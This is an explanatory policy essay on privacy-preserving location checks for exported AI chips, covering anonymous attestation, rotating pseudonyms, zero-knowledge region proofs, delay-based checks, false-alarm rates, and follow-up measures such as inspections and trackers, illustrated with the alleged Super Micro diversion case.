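Ordinary attestation identifies the chip every time. In *Direct Anonymous Attestation*, Brickell, Camenisch and Chen (2004) describe how a device can prove that it is genuine without revealing which device it is. They designed the method for the trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip in many computers.

*Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) describes the flaws in two simpler schemes. Manufacturers could put the same secret key in every device so that all signatures looked alike, but anyone who extracted the key could then pose as a genuine device. Alternatively, each device could generate temporary keys, and a trusted office that knows the device's permanent key could certify them. This works, but the office has to take part constantly, and if it shares its records with the verifier, the device is no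 longer anonymous. A third party that replaced chip identities with temporary labels would have the same weakness.

Anonymous attestation builds on a method that lets a device prove it knows a secret number, *x*, without revealing it. Everyone knows a number *g* and the device's public key, *y = g<sup>x</sup>*. The calculations use a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly calculate *x* from *y*.

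1. The device picks a random number *r* and sends *t = g<sup>r</sup>*.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge, *c*.
3. The device replies with *s = r − cx*.
4. The verifier checks that *t = g<sup>s</sup> × y<sup>c</sup>*.

The check succeeds because the two exponents of *g* on the right add up to *r*. A device that does not know *x* can pass only by guessing the *k*-bit challenge *c* in advance, which has a 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup> chance of success. The reply reveals nothing about *x* because the random *r* masks it.

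In anonymous attestation, the device hides its public key, which would otherwise identify it. It proves, roughly, that the manufacturer has certified a key and that it holds the matching secret. Every genuine device can prove this, so the verifier learns only that one of them has replied.

This requires extra computation. The designers gave most of the work to the host computer because a TPM is slow, but later researchers still found the original scheme a poor fit for phones and other small devices. In a location check, time spent on the proof also makes the chip look farther away. The device can prepare *t* before the challenge arrives, which leaves only a short calculation for the timed part. It must never use the same *r* twice, because two replies made with the same *r* would reveal the secret.

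The industry group that writes the TPM standard adopted the scheme, so it has been practical for two decades. Nvidia's attestation, however, gives each GPU its own certificate, and *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing* notes that this kind of certificate uniquely identifies a device. To support the scheme on its GPUs, Nvidia would have to issue new credentials and write firmware to use them. The server's TPM could not substitute for the GPU, because it would prove only that a genuine TPM had replied.

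Camenisch points out that a corrupt host can also undo anonymity by attaching an identifier to each message. Here the host belongs to the operator, who has no reason to do that, but Nvidia's monitoring agent may be reporting serial numbers from the same server. Smyth, Ryan and Chen (2007), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, found that corrupt administrators could exploit a weakness in the original scheme to violate users' privacy, which is a good reason not to let the company that issues the credentials also run the landmarks.

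### Why some identifier has to remain

A location check would not work if chips were completely anonymous. Suppose the operator ships 1,023 of the 1,024 chips at site B to Shenzhen. If no two replies can be linked, the remaining chip can answer 1,024 times, and the landmark will count 1,024 chips.

Anonymous attestation has an answer to this. Along with its proof, the device sends a pseudonym,

*N = ζ<sup>f</sup>*

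where *f* is the device's secret and *ζ* (zeta) is a number called the base. The device also proves that it calculated *N* from the secret behind its certificate, so it can't make one up. With the same base, a chip always produces the same pseudonym. With a new base it produces a new one, and nobody who lacks the secret can feasibly match the two.

Camenisch lets the verifier decide how often to change the base. For a location check, the natural choice is one new base per checking period, derived from the period's dates. A chip that answers twice in a period uses the same pseudonym both times, so it is counted once. All the pseudonyms change in the next period, so an observer can't follow 256 chips from Johor to Osaka.

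The base must be the same for every landmark and every operator. Otherwise an honest company could briefly lend its chips to a dishonest one, and the chips would be counted for both. Somebody must also compare all the pseudonyms in one place, which is another reason for CSET's central reporting servers.

Investigators can no longer single out a chip. They would learn that 256 were missing but not which ones, and they could not draw a random sample by serial number. According to *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing*, a verifier can revoke a device under the original scheme only if someone has extracted its secret key. A stolen H100 with an intact key would therefore keep passing checks in any permitted country.

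### Proving a region without revealing a position

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Blockchain Based Zero-Knowledge Proof of Location in IoT* (2024) applies this to the locations of connected devices. For an exclusion proof, the statement would be "I know a position, and it lies outside this outline of China", where the outline is public but the position is secret.

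*Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) includes a small program that checks whether a secret point lies inside an outline. The program takes the point and the outline's corners, in effect draws a line from the point, and counts how often the line crosses the outline. An odd count means the point is inside. The prover then shows that it ran the program correctly and got the stated result.

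The program sets up five numerical comparisons for each corner of the map's outline, so a more detailed map takes more computation. A rough outline with 100 corners would need about 500 comparisons. Far from China, there is little reason to use more detail, because a regulator can draw the outline well outside the real border. Extra detail would not help near a border either, because the delay measurement is less precise than the map.

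Other researchers have worked on accuracy and on different kinds of proof. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* (2026) reports that a system called ZKLP can accurately prove that one position is near another. *Spatial Discretization for Fine-Grain Zone Checks with STARKs* (2025) uses a family of proofs called STARKs to check whether a point is in a zone. This research is about phones, digital wallets and connected devices. Adapting it to AI chips would require combining the proofs with a timed, signed reply.

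Linking the proof to a real measurement is the hard part, because the proof doesn't show where the secret position came from. An operator in Shenzhen could type in the coordinates of Osaka and produce a valid proof that Osaka is outside China. To prevent this, a landmark would have to sign the measurement, and the program would have to check the signature as well as the map. The result would then be as reliable as the landmark's timing.

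By then, however, the landmark has seen the measurement, so the proof hides it only from later recipients, such as BIS. If BIS trusts the landmark to sign a distance, it can also trust the landmark to sign the word "pass", which is far simpler than a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof becomes worthwhile when the same measurement has to satisfy several authorities. An operator could keep the landmark's signed receipt, prove to BIS that the chip is not in China, and prove to another government that the chip has not left Japan, without showing the receipt to either.

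The programs behind these proofs are also easy to get wrong. *Context-Binding Gaps in Stateful Zero-Knowledge Proximity Proofs* reports that deployed systems have repeatedly had weaknesses caused by underconstrained circuits, which are programs that fail to check some value and so let a cheat choose it. A proof must also include the period and the chip's pseudonym, or an operator could copy one valid proof for a thousand chips. A signed pass from a well-run landmark is a better choice for a first exclusion check.

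### A check that discloses as little as possible

The following specification is for ruling out forbidden countries and nothing more.

1. **Coverage.** Every data-centre chip exported under the rule takes part, except those licensed for a forbidden country.
2. **Frequency.** Each chip must pass once in every two-week period, at a time the operator chooses.
3. **Test.** A landmark times a signed reply. The reply must arrive soon enough to rule out every forbidden country, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. One pass is enough, and the operator may add delay or use a relay.
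4. **Identity.** The chip gives a pseudonym that changes every period and is the same at every landmark.
5. **Result.** The landmark signs the word "pass", the pseudonym, the period and the version of the country list. It leaves out the delay, the network address and its own name.
6. **Retention.** The landmark deletes the raw data of a pass immediately. It keeps the data of a failure until someone has explained it, and for no more than 30 days without a formal investigation. The reporting server deletes the pseudonyms once it has counted them.
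7. **Custody.** A certified third party runs the landmarks and the reporting servers. It knows how many chips each operator should have, and operators must tell it about sales and scrapped chips.
8. **Reporting.** BIS receives one line per operator, which says that all the chips passed or how many did not.

Today's AI chips can meet all of this except the fourth point. Until they can meet that too, the third party could accept ordinary attestation and use its own secret key, replaced every period, to turn each chip's identity into a temporary label. If the labels were made without a key, anyone with a list of serial numbers could work out which label belonged to which chip. Operators would have to trust the third party to discard the identities and the old keys.

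For the operator with 8,192 H100s, BIS would receive one line every two weeks saying that all the chips had passed. It would not learn the size of the fleet, the number of sites or the countries they are in. If the operator moved 256 chips from Johor to Osaka, the line would stay the same. If the operator shipped them to Shenzhen instead, only 7,936 would pass, and BIS would be told that 256 were missing. The third party would need to know the total to notice a shortfall, so it could also follow the fleet's growth.

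The check could not detect a resale or a move between permitted countries, a restricted company running chips outside China, or a Chinese customer renting them over the internet. A chip could spend almost four weeks in China between passes if someone brought it back in time for the next one. An operator who extracted a chip's key could leave a copy of the key in Johor to respond in the chip's place indefinitely. The check would register that chips in a warehouse had not replied, but it could not distinguish them from chips in Shenzhen.

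## Acting on a failed or missing check

Suppose BIS learns that 256 of an operator's 8,192 chips have not passed their latest check. It knows only that the check did not rule out China for those chips. They may be in Shenzhen, in Johor Bahru behind a slow connection, or in boxes waiting for a new data hall to open. An official who concluded that the 256 chips were in China would often be wrong.

### What a failure establishes

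Some chips fail because they reply too late. If a chip misses the 13-millisecond limit for a landmark in Singapore by 1 millisecond, the distance bound grows to 2,100 kilometres, enough to reach southern Hainan but not the Chinese mainland. All of Malaysia, where the operator says the chip is, also lies within that distance. The chip fails only because the regulator calculated the limit at vacuum speed; over ordinary fibre, a reply from Hainan would have taken at least 20 milliseconds.

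A missing reply gives no distance at all. The pattern of failures can still suggest a cause.

| Possible cause | Typical pattern | What would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow routing | Replies arrive, but late by a similar amount each time | A measurement from a nearer landmark |
| Landmark outage | Chips of many operators fail at one landmark together | A check from another landmark |
| Maintenance or a power cut | A group of chips goes silent and later returns | The operator's maintenance records |
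| Isolated network | The chips have never replied | An audit |
| Transit or storage | Silence before the first reply, or between two sites | Shipping and warehouse records |
| Breakdown | A few scattered chips stop replying | Repair or disposal records |
| Diversion | Replies stop, or always arrive late | Evidence against the innocent explanations |

Some chips will fail checks simply because they have broken down. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, the operator would replace one or two chips every fortnight. BIS can reasonably ignore a handful of scattered failures. But if 256 chips respond to checks for months and then stop on the same day, the operator should have to explain why.

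The excuse that a chip is in storage is harder to test, because a boxed chip cannot reply. A regulator could set a deadline for each new chip's first reply, and extend it if construction runs late. Without a deadline, a front company could keep claiming that its chips were in a warehouse.

### How many flags are real

Sites that have diverted their chips are probably a small minority, so even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 2,000 sites have sent their chips to China, and one round of checks flags 90 per cent of those 10 and 2 per cent of the others. The round would correctly flag 9 sites, miss one, and wrongly flag about 40. Only about 18 per cent of the flagged sites would have diverted chips.

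The general formula is

*share of flags that are real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)*

where *p* is the share of sites that have diverted chips, *d* is the share of those sites that the check flags, and *f* is the share of honest sites that it flags. The table keeps *d* at 90 per cent and varies the other two.

| Diverted sites out of 2,000 | Honest sites flagged | Total flags | Real flags | Share that are real |
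|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| 10 | 2% | 49 | 9 | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 208 | 9 | 4% |
| 10 | 50% | 1,004 | 9 | 1% |
| 100 | 2% | 128 | 90 | 70% |

The table includes a 50 per cent row because IAPS thought that a vacuum-speed limit might fail about half of the chips that were where their owners said, if landmarks were sparse. A regulator would then learn almost nothing from a flag. Adding landmarks until the false-flag rate fell to 0.5 per cent would make nearly half the flags correct, and would probably cost less than investigating hundreds of honest companies.

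In the last row, the check is no better than in the second, but diversion is ten times as common. The last row might describe a group of young companies that placed large orders through little-known resellers. Officials should therefore consider a flag together with whatever else they know about the buyer. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS already looks for diversion using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and overseas inspections. A failed check at a company that an informant has named is much stronger evidence than the same failure at a long-established cloud company.

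False flags also accumulate. If each honest site had an independent 2 per cent chance of failing in each two-week period, about 41 per cent of honest sites would fail at least once within a year.

### From a second measurement to a visit

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using delay checks for continuous detection, video sessions to corroborate them, and site inspections for high-risk exports or anomalies. They rate each method's effectiveness against state-linked buyers, companies that hide behind intermediaries, and brokers set up to supply banned customers. All of these would find a method rated "high" difficult to evade. A sophisticated actor could evade a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced actor could defeat a "low" method alone. The ratings are the authors' judgements, not test results, and they assessed costs without a formal model.

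The last two columns of the table give their ratings, and the steps run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Step | What it shows | Main cost | What it exposes | Effectiveness | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat delay check, nearer landmark | Whether a closer measurement rules out China | Small if a landmark is available | Roughly which city the chip is in | High | Not invasive |
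| Documents | Whether purchases and shipments match the licence | Reviewers' time | Suppliers, quantities, dates, addresses | Low | Not invasive |
| Directed video | Which machines staff can show on request | Staff and auditor time | Building, racks, serial numbers, some system screens | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | Whether the owner can produce a particular chip quickly | Shipping, replacement chips, trained staff | Little about the site | High | Relatively invasive |
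| Site inspection | Which machines are in the building and whether they work | Travel and skilled labour | Layout, inventory, photographs | High | Invasive |

The obvious response to a late reply is to measure again. If the chip in Johor took 14 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore, a nearby landmark on a better-connected network might get a reply in 2 and resolve the doubt. That reading would place the chip within 300 kilometres of the landmark, so the operator would give up some privacy. When a chip doesn't reply at all, a nearer landmark helps only if the fault lay with the first one or the route to it, so an official should move quickly to checking the operator's records.

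An auditor checks the documents by tracing a sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor compares the licence with invoices and purchase orders, then with carriers' tracking data, waybills and the warehouse's receiving records. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of this reading. CNAS (2025), the think tank behind the earlier smuggling estimate, suggests that BIS also require notice whenever a controlled chip changes owner, which would give auditors another record to compare. Forged papers can defeat this check, so it mainly catches unsophisticated smugglers and clears up honest mistakes. The rating "not invasive" seems too generous, since the auditor needs private contracts and warehouse logs.

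In a directed video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while a remote auditor says where to go. The auditor may ask the employee to show a particular rack, open a server, or hold up a code to prove that the video is live. The camera should attach signed times and locations to the video. Avellar and Grunewald's main worry is that software could generate a convincing false feed in real time. They also describe permanent cameras, each within view of another, like those nuclear inspectors use. These are better suited to long-term monitoring than to following up a single failed check, and a camera that stays in the building may reveal more than an hour's tour would.

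Avellar and Grunewald rate returning chips for inspection as highly effective, whereas CSET found that mail-in inspections, like video, were not secure enough. CSET's caution seems justified in countries a short flight from China, such as Malaysia, because an owner could fly a chip back from China and still meet a 24-hour deadline. Staff could guard against replicas and swapped serial numbers by powering up the returned chip and checking that it can produce a valid signature. Returns are still useful when many chips have stopped responding, because an owner who cannot produce any of them has little defense. But if the chips reply under changing pseudonyms, officials must first get a list of serial numbers from the operator.

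Before a site inspection, the operator sends the inspectors its licence, inventory, rack map and shipping records, and the names of the staff who will accompany them. The inspectors check serial numbers on a random sample of machines and photograph what they find. Avellar and Grunewald would store these photographs in a BIS database, which creates another sensitive record to protect. In a shared building, inspectors might also see the equipment of companies that are not under investigation. Even without an exact inventory, inspectors can tell that something is probably wrong if the building has no room for the number of chips the company bought.

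### What the replica servers fooled

Inspectors can visit the right building and still draw the wrong conclusion, as the Super Micro case suggests. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged thousands of replica servers where the Southeast Asian buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. Super Micro's compliance team audited one of the warehouses in August 2025, and the defendants later used some of the same replicas to prepare for a Commerce Department inspection.

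*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates that inspection to December 2025. Before the inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

As the buyer's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors say that two of the defendants, both senior employees, worked to lift the holds. One of them allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear the buyer had enough data-centre space.

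The third defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

If the prosecutors are right, a visit is weak evidence when inspectors rely on labels and the seller's staff can influence who does the audit. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for tampered stickers and test whether the equipment works. They add that a signature from a powered-on chip would be stronger confirmation than a serial number. Inspectors could switch on a few randomly chosen servers and have a nearby landmark time their signed replies. If half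 the servers in a warehouse were replicas, a test of five would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one replica. Many warehouses lack the power and cooling to run a full rack, but inspectors could test one server at a time or take a few to a data centre.

A delay check would not have proved the fraud, because real servers still in their boxes don't reply either. Inspectors could have used it to learn that thousands of expensive machines had never come online, which is a good reason to insist on switching some on. An inspection could then have shown whether the servers were in storage or had been diverted, as long as the inspectors checked more than the labels.

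Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the indictment gave the Chip Security Act new urgency. The House committee approved the bill a week after the indictment, but the bill's drafts do not require auditors to test whether the machines work.

### When the operator resists

An operator may refuse an inspection to protect its customers, but a refusal combined with missing chips is harder to excuse. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 after Megaspeed resisted inspections of its equipment, according to The News International's *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (2026). But Megaspeed says that it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says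 it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Nvidia's decision apparently did not stop Megaspeed from getting its chips. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterwards. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation into possible export violations. None of this proves that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and Huang testified that he had not believed it was doing so.

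A refusal has consequences only if other sellers know about it. BIS can tell them through its Unverified List, which names foreign companies whose legitimacy it could not confirm. Avellar and Grunewald include it among the lists that exporters should check before a sale. A listing would warn every exporter without accusing the company of smuggling. If investigators later confirm a violation, BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign company by itself, but arrests abroad require an indictment and extradition.

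Local authorities can sometimes act more directly. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Those charges and the Super Micro indictment are a good reason to have someone other than the seller carry out the final inspection.

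### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments, and these can follow chips before anyone switches them on. Reuters' *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* cites people in the supply chain who say the trackers are usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers.

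American investigators have used such trackers for decades, for example to follow aircraft parts. Reuters could not establish when they began using them on chips, or how often they do so. Its sources said that the trackers are used only on shipments under investigation and can help build cases against people who profit from smuggling.

| | Hidden tracker | Delay check |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | In transit and storage, while the device has power and a signal | After installation, while the chip is online |
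| What it locates | The box or server holding the device | The chip that signs the reply |
| Likely precision | Metres to hundreds of metres | Tens to thousands of kilometres |
| Which chips it covers | Selected shipments under investigation | Potentially every chip that can go online |
| What the owner knows | Nothing, unless someone finds the device | The owner takes part in the check |

Reuters does not describe the trackers' technology, so the precision in the table is based on the assumption that they use satellite or mobile-phone signals, as most such devices do. That precision would be enough to follow a box to a particular warehouse, port or building, and perhaps to identify the people collecting it. A delay check that precise would be a serious intrusion if it covered every chip. Officials limit the intrusion from trackers to shipments they already suspect, but the buyer has no chance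 to object.

A tracker could reveal that servers had left a Malaysian warehouse for a port, which a delay check would miss. But the tracker would become useless if the recipients found it or threw away the packaging.

### A coarse check for everyone, a finer one for suspects

Location checks could follow the same principle as the trackers. The first check would establish only whether each chip is outside the forbidden countries, and officials would look more closely only at chips that failed. In the example with 2,000 sites, 1,951 would reveal only that they had passed in that round.

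Suppose that measurements from nearer landmarks then cleared 30 of the 40 honest sites but none of the 9 diverted ones, and that maintenance and shipping records cleared another 5 honest ones. Officials would have 14 sites left to examine by video, returns or inspection, including the 9 diverted ones. These clearance rates are invented, but without such cheap follow-up checks, inspectors would have to visit all 49 sites to find the same 9.

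Transformer describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so this saving may determine whether the system works. It also partly answers the complaint in Tech Policy Press that location tracking would require "intensive verification protocols", because only a minority of sites would need intensive checks.

Checking location in stages of increasing precision helps less when a chip does not respond, because a landmark cannot then measure it more finely. Officials must go straight from a very coarse location check to documents or physical evidence. They may also have no detailed history to consult, since a landmark that protects privacy deletes the measured delays and addresses of chips that pass.

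The larger risk is that ordinary network faults become grounds for intrusive inquiries. A company with a poor internet connection could then lose much of the privacy that a coarse check was supposed to protect. If faults are random, a large share of honest operators will attract attention at some point each year. If poor routing causes them, the same few operators will fail repeatedly. Many of these would probably be in Southeast Asia, where landmarks may be sparse and local traffic sometimes crosses borders, or in places such as Seoul, where the time limit is tight.

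Requiring two failures in a row would remove most false alarms caused by brief faults. If failures are independent, only about one honest site in the example would fail twice, and the check would still flag 8 of the 10 diverted sites. But a site with poor routing would fail both times, and smugglers would gain another two weeks. The better remedy for poor routing is for the regulator to pay for another landmark.

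A sensible rule would let officials respond to a failed check only by measuring again and asking for an explanation. They should need further evidence before demanding video, returned chips or a visit, such as contradictory records, a credible tip, or a large group of chips that hasn't responded by a deadline. They should delete the finer measurements once they clear the site. The regulator should also publish how often honest sites fail in each country, so that operators and legislators can see whether failures come mostly from smuggling or bad connections.

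### How much this would help enforcement

CSET supports location checks as an enforcement tool, with reservations. It concludes that the United States could deploy them at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that they would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It recommends a central system of delay checks, with physical inspections to investigate the leads. It also warns that "significant shortcomings" limit the checks' effectiveness and net value, and that these shortcomings have received too little attention.

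CSET's assessment is more cautious than Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating for delay checks. They describe ways to manipulate delays or compromise landmarks, and acknowledge the gap during shipping and storage. Since nobody has measured how a worldwide system performs against capable smugglers, CSET's assessment fits the evidence better. CSET also prefers delay checks to inspections on cost, which is credible, but this preference comes from simulations whose results depend on the assumed prices and detection rates.

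Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that enforcement broadly aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. A check that misses some chips can still serve that aim, because a ring moving thousands of them has to keep every batch offline, get around the check, or risk an investigation. Each option costs money, which would deter some smugglers, but Feldgoise says that exactly how much is "unknowable".
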